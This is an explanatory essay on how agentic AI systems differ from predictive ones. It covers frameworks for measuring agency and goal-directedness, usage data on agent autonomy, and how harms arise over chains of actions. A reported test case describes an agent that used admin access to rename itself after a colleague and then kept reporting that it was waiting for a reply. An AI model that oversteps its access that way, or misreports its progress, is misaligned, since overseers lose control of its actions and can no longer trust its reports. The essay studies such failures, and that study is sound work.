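# Harms from Increasingly Agentic AI Systems: What Sets Them Apart, How They Are Classified and How They Can Be Anticipated

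## From systems that predict to systems that act

An agentic AI system, or agent, perceives, decides and acts over several steps towards a goal someone has given it. Most agents today combine a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with software that lets the model take actions such as running code, sending email and moving money. Earlier research on the harms of algorithms dealt mostly with systems that produce a score, a label or a text and leave a person to act on it. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) argued that systems that act themselves bring further harms, and that researchers should anticipate those harms.

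Credit scoring is an example of the older arrangement. A bank's predictive model takes an applicant's income, debts and payment history and estimates the chance of default, say 7%. A loan officer reads the estimate, perhaps calls the applicant about a gap in the record, and approves or refuses the loan. The model may be badly wrong, or wrong more often about some groups than others, and a busy officer may follow it without much thought. Still, nothing happens to the applicant until the officer, or a fixed rule the bank wrote in advance, turns the estimate into a decision.

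Suppose the bank now gives the job to an agent, with the instruction to clear the day's applications and keep expected losses under a limit. The agent opens the first file, finds a payslip missing and writes to the applicant to ask for it. It looks up the employer, though nobody told it to, then queries a credit bureau, works out an interest rate and sends an offer. Once the applicant has signed, it releases the funds. It may well use the old predictive model as one tool among several. An error that the officer might have caught as an odd number on a screen can now reach the applicant as a letter or a payment.

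### Once round the loop

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the word "agent" only for a model that directs its own process and choice of tools instead of following a fixed script. Such a system plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs human input. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists four parts of an agent: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools it can use, and the environment it runs in, which determines the files, websites and systems it can reach.

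In a typical turn of the loan agent's loop, the harness gives the model its standing instructions, the goal and a record of what has happened so far. The model can only produce output such as text, so it writes a request, for example to query the credit bureau about the applicant. Software then checks the request against the agent's permissions. In Anthropic's products, a user can set an action to always run, wait for approval or never run. A bank might let its agent read files freely but require a signature before any offer goes out. If the action is permitted, the tool runs and its result goes back to the model as a new observation. The model then chooses its next action.

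An agent also needs memory for a long task. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so the agent has to keep notes or files and reread them later. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) lists memory and the capability of the underlying model among the factors that determine how complex a goal an agent can pursue over an extended period.

Unlike a script, an agent can change its plan in response to what it observes. Anthropic gives the example of Claude filing receipts from a business trip. The expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude does not know the cap or what other rules might apply, so it asks the user whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. With the user's agreement, it reads the policy, changes its plan and carries on.

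The part of the system that matters most varies with the harm, but an agent's tools limit which harms it can cause. Stein sorts tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. A faulty agent with only reasoning tools can mislead its user but cannot empty a bank account. Autonomy, meaning how much an agent does between points of human involvement, is configured separately. The same coding agent, with the same tools, can stop for approval at every edit or work through a whole job on a single prompt.

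A harm is damage that someone suffers, such as the loss of a house purchase because the loan agent wrongly withdrew an offer. A hazard is a condition that could cause harm, such as the agent's permission to release funds without review, even if every payment so far has been correct. An incident is a recorded event in which harm happened or nearly did, including a wrong payment that the bank's fraud desk stops in time. Harm can also occur without a recorded incident, which is a problem when damage accumulates slowly. Harm is called realised if a real party has suffered it, and demonstrated if researchers have only shown that it could happen, usually in a test.

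### Earlier catalogues and the 2023 paper

Before language-model agents appeared, researchers had already documented many harms from algorithms, including unfair decisions in hiring, policing and health care, toxic text from language models, and invasions of privacy. Most of these harms can occur even when a system takes no actions itself. Several groups had also classified them. Laura Weidinger and colleagues published a taxonomy of risks from language models in 2022. *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby et al., 2023) reviewed 172 pieces of earlier research and found five themes. Allocative harms deny people loans, jobs or other resources. Quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some groups than for others. Representational harms include demeaning stereotypes, interpersonal harms include harassment and the loss of privacy, and harms to social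 systems include the spread of false information.

Chan and his co-authors wrote for the same readers, and one of them, Shalaleh Rismani, worked on both papers. Chan was at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and 14 of his 21 co-authors were at the University of Cambridge. They prepared the paper for the 2023 Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Chicago, where members of the FATE community meet (the E stands for ethics). Members had already been urging one another to anticipate harms instead of only documenting them afterwards, because companies kept releasing new kinds of system with few regulatory barriers and the damage fell disproportionately on marginalised groups.

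Chan and colleagues applied that advice to agency, which they treated as a matter of degree and as separate from consciousness and moral responsibility. They wrote partly to correct the common view that algorithms are instructions that do what their developers intend. They pointed out that a developer who trains a system to reach a goal does not specify how it will get there, and that the system can pursue the goal in a harmful way even without a bug.

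They also expected more agentic systems because many people had reasons to build them. A company whose software needs less human steering saves on labour. Armed forces fear that a rival will act faster than they can. Researchers want the prestige. The regulation then under discussion did not cover the development of agentic systems. Agency might also emerge from general improvements without anyone designing for it. The paper's examples from the time now look modest: a system that learned by trial and error to control the cooling of Google's data centres, a program the startup Adept was developing to find and buy an item online from one typed command, and AutoGPT, which chained calls to a language model to carry out a task on the user's computer.

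Chan and colleagues anticipate three groups of harms: systemic and delayed harms, a loss of people's collective power to decide, and extreme concentrations of power. They also anticipate harms that nobody has yet identified.

Chan and colleagues granted that predictions of rapid progress in AI had a poor record and that language models in early 2023 were bad at planning, but they argued that larger models trained on more data would become appreciably more agentic even without a breakthrough. They also considered the objection that deployed AI often fails, which might deter companies, and answered that hype and investment had so far outweighed failure and that cycles of deployment and failure had continued. Critics might also object that talking about future systems makes them seem inevitable and so excuses the people building them. Chan and colleagues replied that people can campaign to ban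 a technology and still prepare in case the campaign fails.

Events have since resolved the doubts about pace and adoption, but no usage figure can confirm or dispel the worry about inevitability.

### How far agents now act alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the most detailed public evidence on how agents behave in ordinary use. It draws on millions of interactions from two sources. Anthropic can follow work from start to finish in Claude Code, its coding agent. In traffic from thousands of customers who connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic can see individual tool calls (each a request to one tool) but cannot reliably join them into sessions.

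Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and the new users brought different work. The earlier rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it, along with more capable models.

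People also supervise Claude differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. That is plausible, but experienced users may instead bring harder tasks that need more correction.

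Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the customer traffic. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

These figures are reassuring but uncertain, because Claude itself classified the calls from their context. When Anthropic's staff checked a selection by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it had found no human involved, but it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the company treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates can also miss human involvement, since customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. The classification also could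 not separate real use from tests, and several of the riskiest groups of actions looked like security exercises. Humans were involved in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

In a sample of this size, 0.8% is still about 8,000 calls. It is also a share of single calls, and agents make many calls per task, so it doesn't measure the risk of a whole task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a June study of some 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that one prompt sets off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. If every action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a chain of ten would include at least one irreversible action about 8% of the time, and a chain of a hundred about 55%. The true shares are probably lower, because irreversible actions surely cluster in certain uses.

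The June study also shows that people made about 70% of the planning decisions in a session (what to do, and what counts as done) but only about 20% of the execution decisions. They delegated most of the choices about how to do the work to the agent. The study covers only interactive sessions, so it omits the substantial share of use in which no person is exchanging messages with Claude.

This evidence covers only one company's models, and software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in the February sample. Stein's study looks across companies and covers 177,436 publicly available tools built for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. The share of action tools in total use rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called the tool, but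 the shift is large. Much of it comes from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

OpenAI's data show the same trend, and more strongly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work, whose weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of the year. On 11 June the median OpenAI employee using Codex had agents running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, a total that combines the hours of agents working in parallel and includes pauses of up to 30 minutes. Running times outside OpenAI were substantially lower, and about two thirds of outside users never had two agents working at once. But outside users were also requesting larger tasks. By May, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming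 work* (2026), a quarter of sampled individual users had requested at least one task that a language model estimated would take a person more than eight hours.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. People were still involved, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight human hours had needed at least one intervention over the preceding six months. According to a November update summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour research tasks without intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI's researchers changed what they delegated over those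 months, so some of the gain may come from people choosing better tasks for their agents.

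## What makes one system more agentic than another

A thermostat can run for years without human attention, far longer than any coding agent, yet hardly anyone would call it the more agentic of the two. Running time is only part of the matter. Chan and colleagues name four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency:

- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal that its operators or designers have set without their spelling out how to reach it.
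- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, or to make predictions over a long horizon.

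To write a literature review with a search engine, a researcher types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the text. A more agentic system does all of this when given only the topic. The researcher no longer has to say which papers are relevant, and may no longer be able to.

Chan and colleagues draw on principal-agent theory, which studies delegation. A principal, such as a shareholder, gives a task to an agent, such as a manager, who has different incentives and information. The principal doesn't tell the agent how to do the task, and so gives up some control over how it is done. Chan and colleagues treat people as the principal and algorithmic systems as the agent.

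### Degrees instead of a threshold

Chan and colleagues do not define a point at which a system becomes an agent. Philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists all use the word differently, and a yes-or-no definition would have committed the paper to one side of a long-standing disagreement. Definitions still differ. OpenAI's, unlike Anthropic's, stresses independent completion of tasks, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents*. Singapore's government concedes in its January 2026 governance framework for agentic AI that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent", as Raji and Bashir (2026) report in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*.

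A system that exceeds another on all four characteristics is more agentic. But if one plans further ahead and the other acts more directly, the scheme cannot rank them, because Chan and colleagues do not weight the characteristics. They say only that the characteristics raise agency "particularly in combination". This is plausible. A system with an open-ended goal may draw up a bad plan, but a person who must approve each action can still stop it. Without that approval, the plan goes straight into effect.

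Chan and colleagues did not score individual systems, so the placements below are interpretations of their definitions. "Production" means the live systems that a company's customers use.

| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Low | High | Moderate | None |
| Factory robot | Low | High, within the factory | Low | Low |
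| Credit score read by a loan officer | Moderate | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Recommender trained for long-run engagement | High | Fairly high | High | High |
| Coding agent with production access | High | High | High | Moderate to high |

Several of these ratings are open to dispute. A literal reader would score the thermostat high on goal-directedness, because holding a room at 20°C is a quantifiable objective and the thermostat acts as if someone had built it to do that. The case for "moderate" is that it has only one method of pursuing the objective and keeps using it even when it fails.

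Chan and colleagues give a factory robot as an example of a system that is autonomous but has no agency. They reason that it stays within the factory and that its actions affect only the intended outcome, the product on the line. Neither reason is among the four characteristics, and the robot rates highly on directness of impact, the characteristic they say corresponds most closely to autonomy. Their conclusion is easier to defend on the grounds that engineers specify the robot's movements and it plans nothing. It would be harder to deny agency to a robot that worked out its own movements from a goal. In any case, "no agency" fits poorly with a scheme that treats agency as a matter of degree.

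The wording of the definitions makes the credit score hard to rate. A model that estimates default over five years makes predictions over a long horizon, which counts towards long-term planning even though the model does not plan. It also has some underspecification, because its developers left the formula to the training process. Its directness goes from low to high if the bank automatically refuses every applicant below a cut-off, even though the model's code stays the same. This suggests that agency is a property of the deployed system, not of the model alone.

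The recommender acts directly in that no employee approves each suggestion, but it can affect users only through what they choose to watch or read. It scores high on planning because it is trained by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward, and the reward is engagement over a long period. Meta, YouTube and Spotify had deployed recommenders of this general type by 2023. The coding agent's underspecification varies by request, since "make the checkout page faster" leaves it far more choice than "rename this variable".

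### Agency and autonomy

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, in six grades adapted from a scale for self-driving cars. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, mediated by people, or physical. Goal complexity ranges from a single goal with an obvious path to goals that require balancing many subgoals. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle.

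They give AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, 3 out of 5 for autonomy, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. AlphaGo gets 1 for efficacy because it cannot change anything outside a game, while Claude gets 3. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for both autonomy and efficacy but 2 for generality, where Claude gets 3.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme only partly overlaps with the 2023 list. Autonomy and efficacy together cover most of directness of impact. They also account for how much a system can affect, which is what Chan and colleagues seem to have had in mind when they ruled out the factory robot. Goal complexity differs from goal-directedness, since a system may pursue a very simple goal with great persistence. Generality has no counterpart in the 2023 list, under which a recommender that only makes recommendations can still be highly agentic. Underspecification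 appears explicitly in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme only in the top grade of goal complexity, where an agent can interpret underspecified objectives.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale also fits coding agents poorly. They define a mediated environment as one where a system reaches the real world only through people, and a physical environment as one that contains tangible objects. An agent can delete a live customer database without a human intermediary or any contact with a tangible object, so its action fits neither definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge something similar when they describe Claude as working mainly in a mediated environment but able to act more directly through other software.

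*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over at any time. At the third level, the agent leads and asks the user, as a consultant, for advice and preferences. It contacts an approver only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action. At the highest level, the user is an observer, who can only read the logs and press an emergency switch.

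Feng and colleagues illustrate that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy with an example in which the model, tools and request stay the same at each level. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms and the user does the research. When the user is an observer, the agent delivers a finished report. Autonomy and agency can also vary independently. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

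These scales describe supervision well but leave out much of what Chan and colleagues wanted to capture. They don't measure how much the instruction leaves the agent to decide, and a person counted as an approver may approve requests without reading them. Feng and colleagues describe a similar problem with safety tests. Suppose one agent, with an observer, can earn money by itself, while an otherwise similar agent needs an approver to click once. A test of what each can do alone would rate the second as safer, although the two pose much the same risks.

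### Two formal accounts

None of these schemes explains what it means for a system to have a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that people are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps them predict what it will do, an approach he calls the intentional stance. For example, a chess player can predict a computer's moves better by assuming that it wants to win than by studying its circuits.

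Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, worry that a purely behavioural test of this sort can count accidents as agency. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks the water, as something trying to stop it would, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper therefore defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently.

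They illustrate this with a mouse on the middle square of three. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, its chance of cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it heads left, its chance is 0.30. The experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts heading left. The same happens if the cheese keeps its original odds but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four.

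Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into a procedure. They draw a causal graph that contains the events (the move, the position, the cheese) and the rules that govern each one. If changing the rules of the environment changes the rule for choosing moves, they classify the move as a decision. Further tests identify what the decision is meant to achieve.

The two accounts treat the systems in the table differently. Saying that a thermostat wants the room warm predicts its behavior correctly, but describing its switch predicts it just as well. Kenton and colleagues imagine a heater that starts to cool the room. The thermostat would keep the heater on as the room got colder, so by their definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as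 an agent. The same reasoning applies to a factory robot with a fixed program.

The intentional stance does little to help predict the credit score, since the bank can simply run the formula. If refusing a loan began to push applicants into default on their other debts, a fixed formula would not change. The case is less clear if the bank retrains the model every quarter, because the changed effect may show up in the next batch of data.

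Both accounts fit the recommender better. Describing it as seeking viewing time helps predict its behaviour, and while it is still learning, it will adapt if long videos start to drive users away. A frozen copy would not adapt. Kenton and colleagues accept that a policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, although they count the training process that produced it as one.

The coding agent is the hardest case for Kenton and colleagues. Its model is usually frozen too, but it can read documentation. If it reads that the deploy command now wipes the database, a competent coding agent will look for another command. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because it is easy to tell them about such changes, and the same seems to be true of coding agents. A sceptic could answer that the agent is still following one fixed policy, which takes documentation as an input. The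 intentional stance avoids this puzzle, because anyone who works with a coding agent predicts its behaviour by asking what it is trying to do.

### Is machine agency a myth?

Some scholars think all talk of AI agency is misleading. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) argued that the designers of computational artefacts control how those artefacts behave. They warned of "sociotechnical blindness", the belief that AI systems came to be as they are without human intervention. Leufer (2020) described AI agency as a myth that hides human agency, including the often exploitative labour that AI depends on.

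Chan and colleagues accept the points about blindness and labour but draw the opposite conclusion. They use the word "agency" to mark developers' real lack of control, and they argue that people who rule out machine agency in principle will not notice when they hand decisions over to machines. Too much faith in designers is also dangerous. Chan and colleagues cite Robinette and colleagues (2016), who found that people in an emergency will follow a robot into further danger because they assume its designers are capable and responsible.

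*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this reply. In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open OpenAI model, moved through grids towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, though nobody had asked it to, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Perhaps it had learned from its training text that keys in puzzles are worth having.

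Calling a system agentic is useful only if it helps us predict that the system will look for another route when the obvious one is blocked, for example by a locked door. A thermostat never does this. Lack of control is not enough to show agency, since nobody controls the weather or the stock market either.

The critics are also right that people keep a great deal of control. Developers choose the objective, the training data, the tools and the permissions, and Kenton and colleagues trace much of the goal-directedness of simple systems back to the process that made them. Johnson and Verdicchio's claim holds for whether a system exists and what it may touch. It fails for how a trained system goes about its task. (Whether talk of agency excuses the people involved is a separate matter, since employers can answer for staff whose every move they do not dictate.)

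### Measuring goal-directedness

Most attempts to measure agency so far have focused on goal-directedness. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that Kenton and colleagues' method gives only a yes-or-no answer. They turn Dennett's idea into a number by measuring how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

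If a mouse with two possible moves goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model of a cheese-seeking mouse that sometimes makes mistakes also gives that move a probability of 0.8. MacDermott and colleagues score a prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, which here is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A prediction that gives each move a probability of 0.5 scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that moves at random has a goal-directedness of 0.

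MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure has three properties that any such measure should have. Doubling all the values attached to outcomes does not change it, it is lowest for random behaviour and highest for uniquely optimal behaviour, and it is zero for anything the system cannot affect. But the result depends heavily on which goals the observer tests, so a system strongly directed towards an untested goal will look aimless. It also depends on the conditions of the test, and two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations.

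A low score may also reflect incompetence. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. The researchers first test how accurately the model estimates a block's height when that is its only job, and use the result to calculate how tall a tower it should be able to build. Suppose random choice gives 15 cm on average and the model should be able to reach 17 cm. If it reaches 16 cm, it scores 0.5, because that is halfway between the two.

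Every model tested took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Urging one model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores don't show how current agents would perform. The more lasting finding is that models ranked in roughly the same order across different tasks, which suggests that the test measures a stable trait.

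Many other tests of agents measure skill along with how agentic a system is. The Tool Dexterity Index, which Lassiter and Bent list, gives an agent a point for the best use of a tool and deducts one for misuse. This scoring is sensible for a buyer but may mislead someone concerned with harm, since a clumsy agent scores lower yet can pursue its goal just as hard and cause more damage.

Behaviour alone also cannot distinguish an agent that shares its user's goal from one that behaves well because doing so is currently to its advantage. Arghal and colleagues therefore examined their model's internal activity too. They trained probes, small programs designed to extract information from that activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some of its apparent mistakes may have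 been reasonable moves based on an inaccurate map. The grid was much simpler than a company's production systems, since it had only two dimensions and the model could see all of it.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry, and its run is consistent with all three. Further experiments can distinguish some of these goals, but finer distinctions always remain. When two mice compete, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. They conclude that a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

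*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) extends the doubt about goals to agency as a whole, arguing that even the boundary between a system and its surroundings is a choice. The sceptic's argument about the coding agent and its documentation depended on such a choice. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. It proposes three ordered classes of information processing and limits agency to systems capable of the highest. This condition could rule out some systems, but it would not show how agentic the others are.

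Agency can be measured against a chosen frame of reference when studying harm, just as traffic police measure speed against the road. A bank can decide in advance what it cares about, such as customers' money and the integrity of its records, and test how strongly an agent's behaviour is directed towards each. It would need to test the whole deployed system and to vary the conditions as Kenton and colleagues do with the mouse.

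The other three characteristics have had less attention. An agent's permissions and approval settings are a fair guide to its directness of impact. For planning, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring the length of the tasks an agent can reliably complete, judged by the effort people need for the same work. Underspecification is harder to quantify, because instructions to the same agent may range from a single sentence to forty numbered steps.

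## Whether agency makes harms different in kind

An AI agent can cause harms that people and simpler programs could already cause. If a bank wrongly freezes a customer's account, she can't get at her money, whether a clerk misread a fraud score or an agent froze the account on its own. So it isn't obvious that agency brings new kinds of harm and not just more of the familiar ones.

Chan and colleagues argue that it does. They name two differences from the automated decision-making that earlier research had studied: underspecification, and the ability to make decisions over a long period in an open-ended environment. They also accept that many harms of automated decisions apply to agents. Their reasoning, combined with that of later writers, runs roughly as follows:

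1. Agents do more between one human check and the next.
2. In that interval their outputs become actions, and the actions change what they meet next.
3. The agent picks the means, so its designers cannot list its actions beforehand.
4. Some harms therefore lie in a course of action and in no single output, and anyone who checks outputs one at a time will miss them.

### Between one check and the next

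The usage figures from Anthropic and OpenAI support the claim that agents do more between human checks. Computers were already making decisions without people long before agents existed. A bank's fraud system can block a card without human review, and a trading program can place thousands of orders before anyone looks, but people chose in advance what kind of action each program could take. An agent makes more of the choices itself between checks, and may take a hundred actions of a dozen kinds before anyone sees the first.

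Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risk to people grows as users cede more control. The four researchers, at the AI company Hugging Face, describe five levels of agent. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model selects between branches of the program. At the third, it selects a tool and the tool's inputs, and at the fourth, it determines whether the program continues and which step comes next. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

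They then consider fourteen values and judge that risk rises with autonomy for nine of them. For four of the nine (privacy, security, safety and flexibility), they attribute the risk mainly to people giving up control. For the other five, including accuracy and truthfulness, the risk starts in the underlying model and is present at every level of autonomy, but more autonomy makes it worse. For the remaining five values, such as efficiency and equity, more autonomy brings both benefits and risks.

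These judgements rest on published research, product descriptions and news reports, and Mitchell and colleagues did not measure how often harm occurs at each level. Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the error. The computers were not agents, and although the episode shows how valuable a human check between a prediction and an action can be, it does not show how often an agent's user would need one.

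Systems that are not agents can also change the data they later encounter. A prediction can alter the outcome it predicts, which computer scientists call performative prediction. If a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges more interest, the larger repayments make default more likely, and later data seem to confirm the rating. Chan and colleagues themselves point out that a simple predictive algorithm can, depending on its training, shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them.

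The credit model and an agent differ in how quickly the effects of their outputs return to them. The credit model influences the bank's lending policy, and the effects reach the model only when the bank retrains it months later, so an analyst has time to notice them. An agent that changes a database record may read it back a second later and base its next step on it. This is only a difference of speed, but it can determine whether anyone has a chance to step in.

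### Unforeseen means

Conventional software also does things its authors never foresaw. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a worm meant to gauge the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread far faster than he expected, and within hours it had reached some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares the worm with the agent break-ins of summer 2026. It calls both "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex systems produce even when managed flawlessly.

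The comparison is fair with respect to surprise, but programmers at MIT and Berkeley were able to learn how the worm worked by analyzing its code overnight. An agent's code does not spell out the actions it will take, and there may be no bug to fix.

Designers can list an agent's tools and permissions but not every way of combining them. Ten tools and twenty steps allow 10²⁰ sequences, even before counting what the agent types into each tool. An agent's unforeseen methods matter only where its permissions let it affect something people care about. Nobody could have listed AlphaGo's games beforehand either, but they harmed no one because the program could only place stones on a board.

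### When every step looks acceptable

Suppose the loan agent must clear the day's applications. At five o'clock it asks an applicant for a missing payslip, and at six it closes the file as incomplete because the payslip has not arrived. Each step is proper on its own, but the applicant loses the loan because the agent allowed only an hour between them.

Predictive models also cause harm that no single output reveals. An auditor cannot tell from one credit score that a model is biased against women, but could from thousands. The auditor would find the same bias with the scores in any order, whereas the harm in the payslip case depends on the order and timing of the agent's actions. Chan and colleagues make a related point about explanation, that analyzing one decision is unlikely to reveal the plan behind a long series of them.

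Agents have shown this pattern in tests, including a run in a simulated software company described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026). An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It had administrator access to the company chat, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent a message addressed to Alex to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single step was a familiar model error and that the damage came from how the steps connected. This is only partly convincing, because a rule against editing the staff directory would have stopped the renaming, though it would not have corrected the agent's belief that Alex had received the message.

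*Agents of Chaos* (2026) likewise describes new failures that arise "at the interface between language, tools, memory, and delegated authority", and finds that they are a risk even when the model does isolated tasks well.

The most serious objection is that ordinary engineering can deal with these harms. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They recommend methods from other fields rather than human approval of every action, which they think would either become a formality or put a system at a disadvantage against less safe competitors. "Least privilege" gives a program only the access its task requires. A circuit breaker halts the program when it crosses a preset limit. Monitoring alerts a person to unusual behaviour, and designers can make actions reversible. In the institute's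 later *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they also argue for resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm, mainly as a defence against misuse.

Yet these methods restrict what a system can reach, monitor it over time or make its effects easier to repair, and none depends on judging outputs one at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor even give a good example of harm that arises from a course of action. An attacker uses AI to scan social media, pick out employees who have posted personal details, write each of them a persuasive email and exploit the passwords they give away. A model that receives only the request for an email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the harm comes from how the attacker combines the tasks.

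They therefore accept much of the argument but dispute how much alarm it warrants. They expect businesses to avoid poorly controlled AI because it makes too many errors to be useful, and organisations to require reliable performance on minor tasks before giving AI access to anything important. But they concede that letting AI complete larger tasks from end to end will increase safety risks, and that governments have done too little to build resilience.

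### The arithmetic of long tasks

Small error rates matter more in long chains. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance that 100 steps all go right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If an AI agent has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, its chance of completing a task without error falls below one half at 69 steps and is 37% at 100 steps. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the chance to 90% at 100 steps, but it is again 37% at 1,000 steps.

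Volume matters too. Take a million actions, of which 0.8% are irreversible, the share in Anthropic's sample. If 1% of the irreversible actions are wrong, the number of mistakes that nobody can undo is

1,000,000 × 0.008 × 0.01 = 80

Many of the eighty might be trivial, such as an email sent to the wrong customer. The 1% is also an assumption, and it will be too high if people or agents are more careful with irreversible steps.

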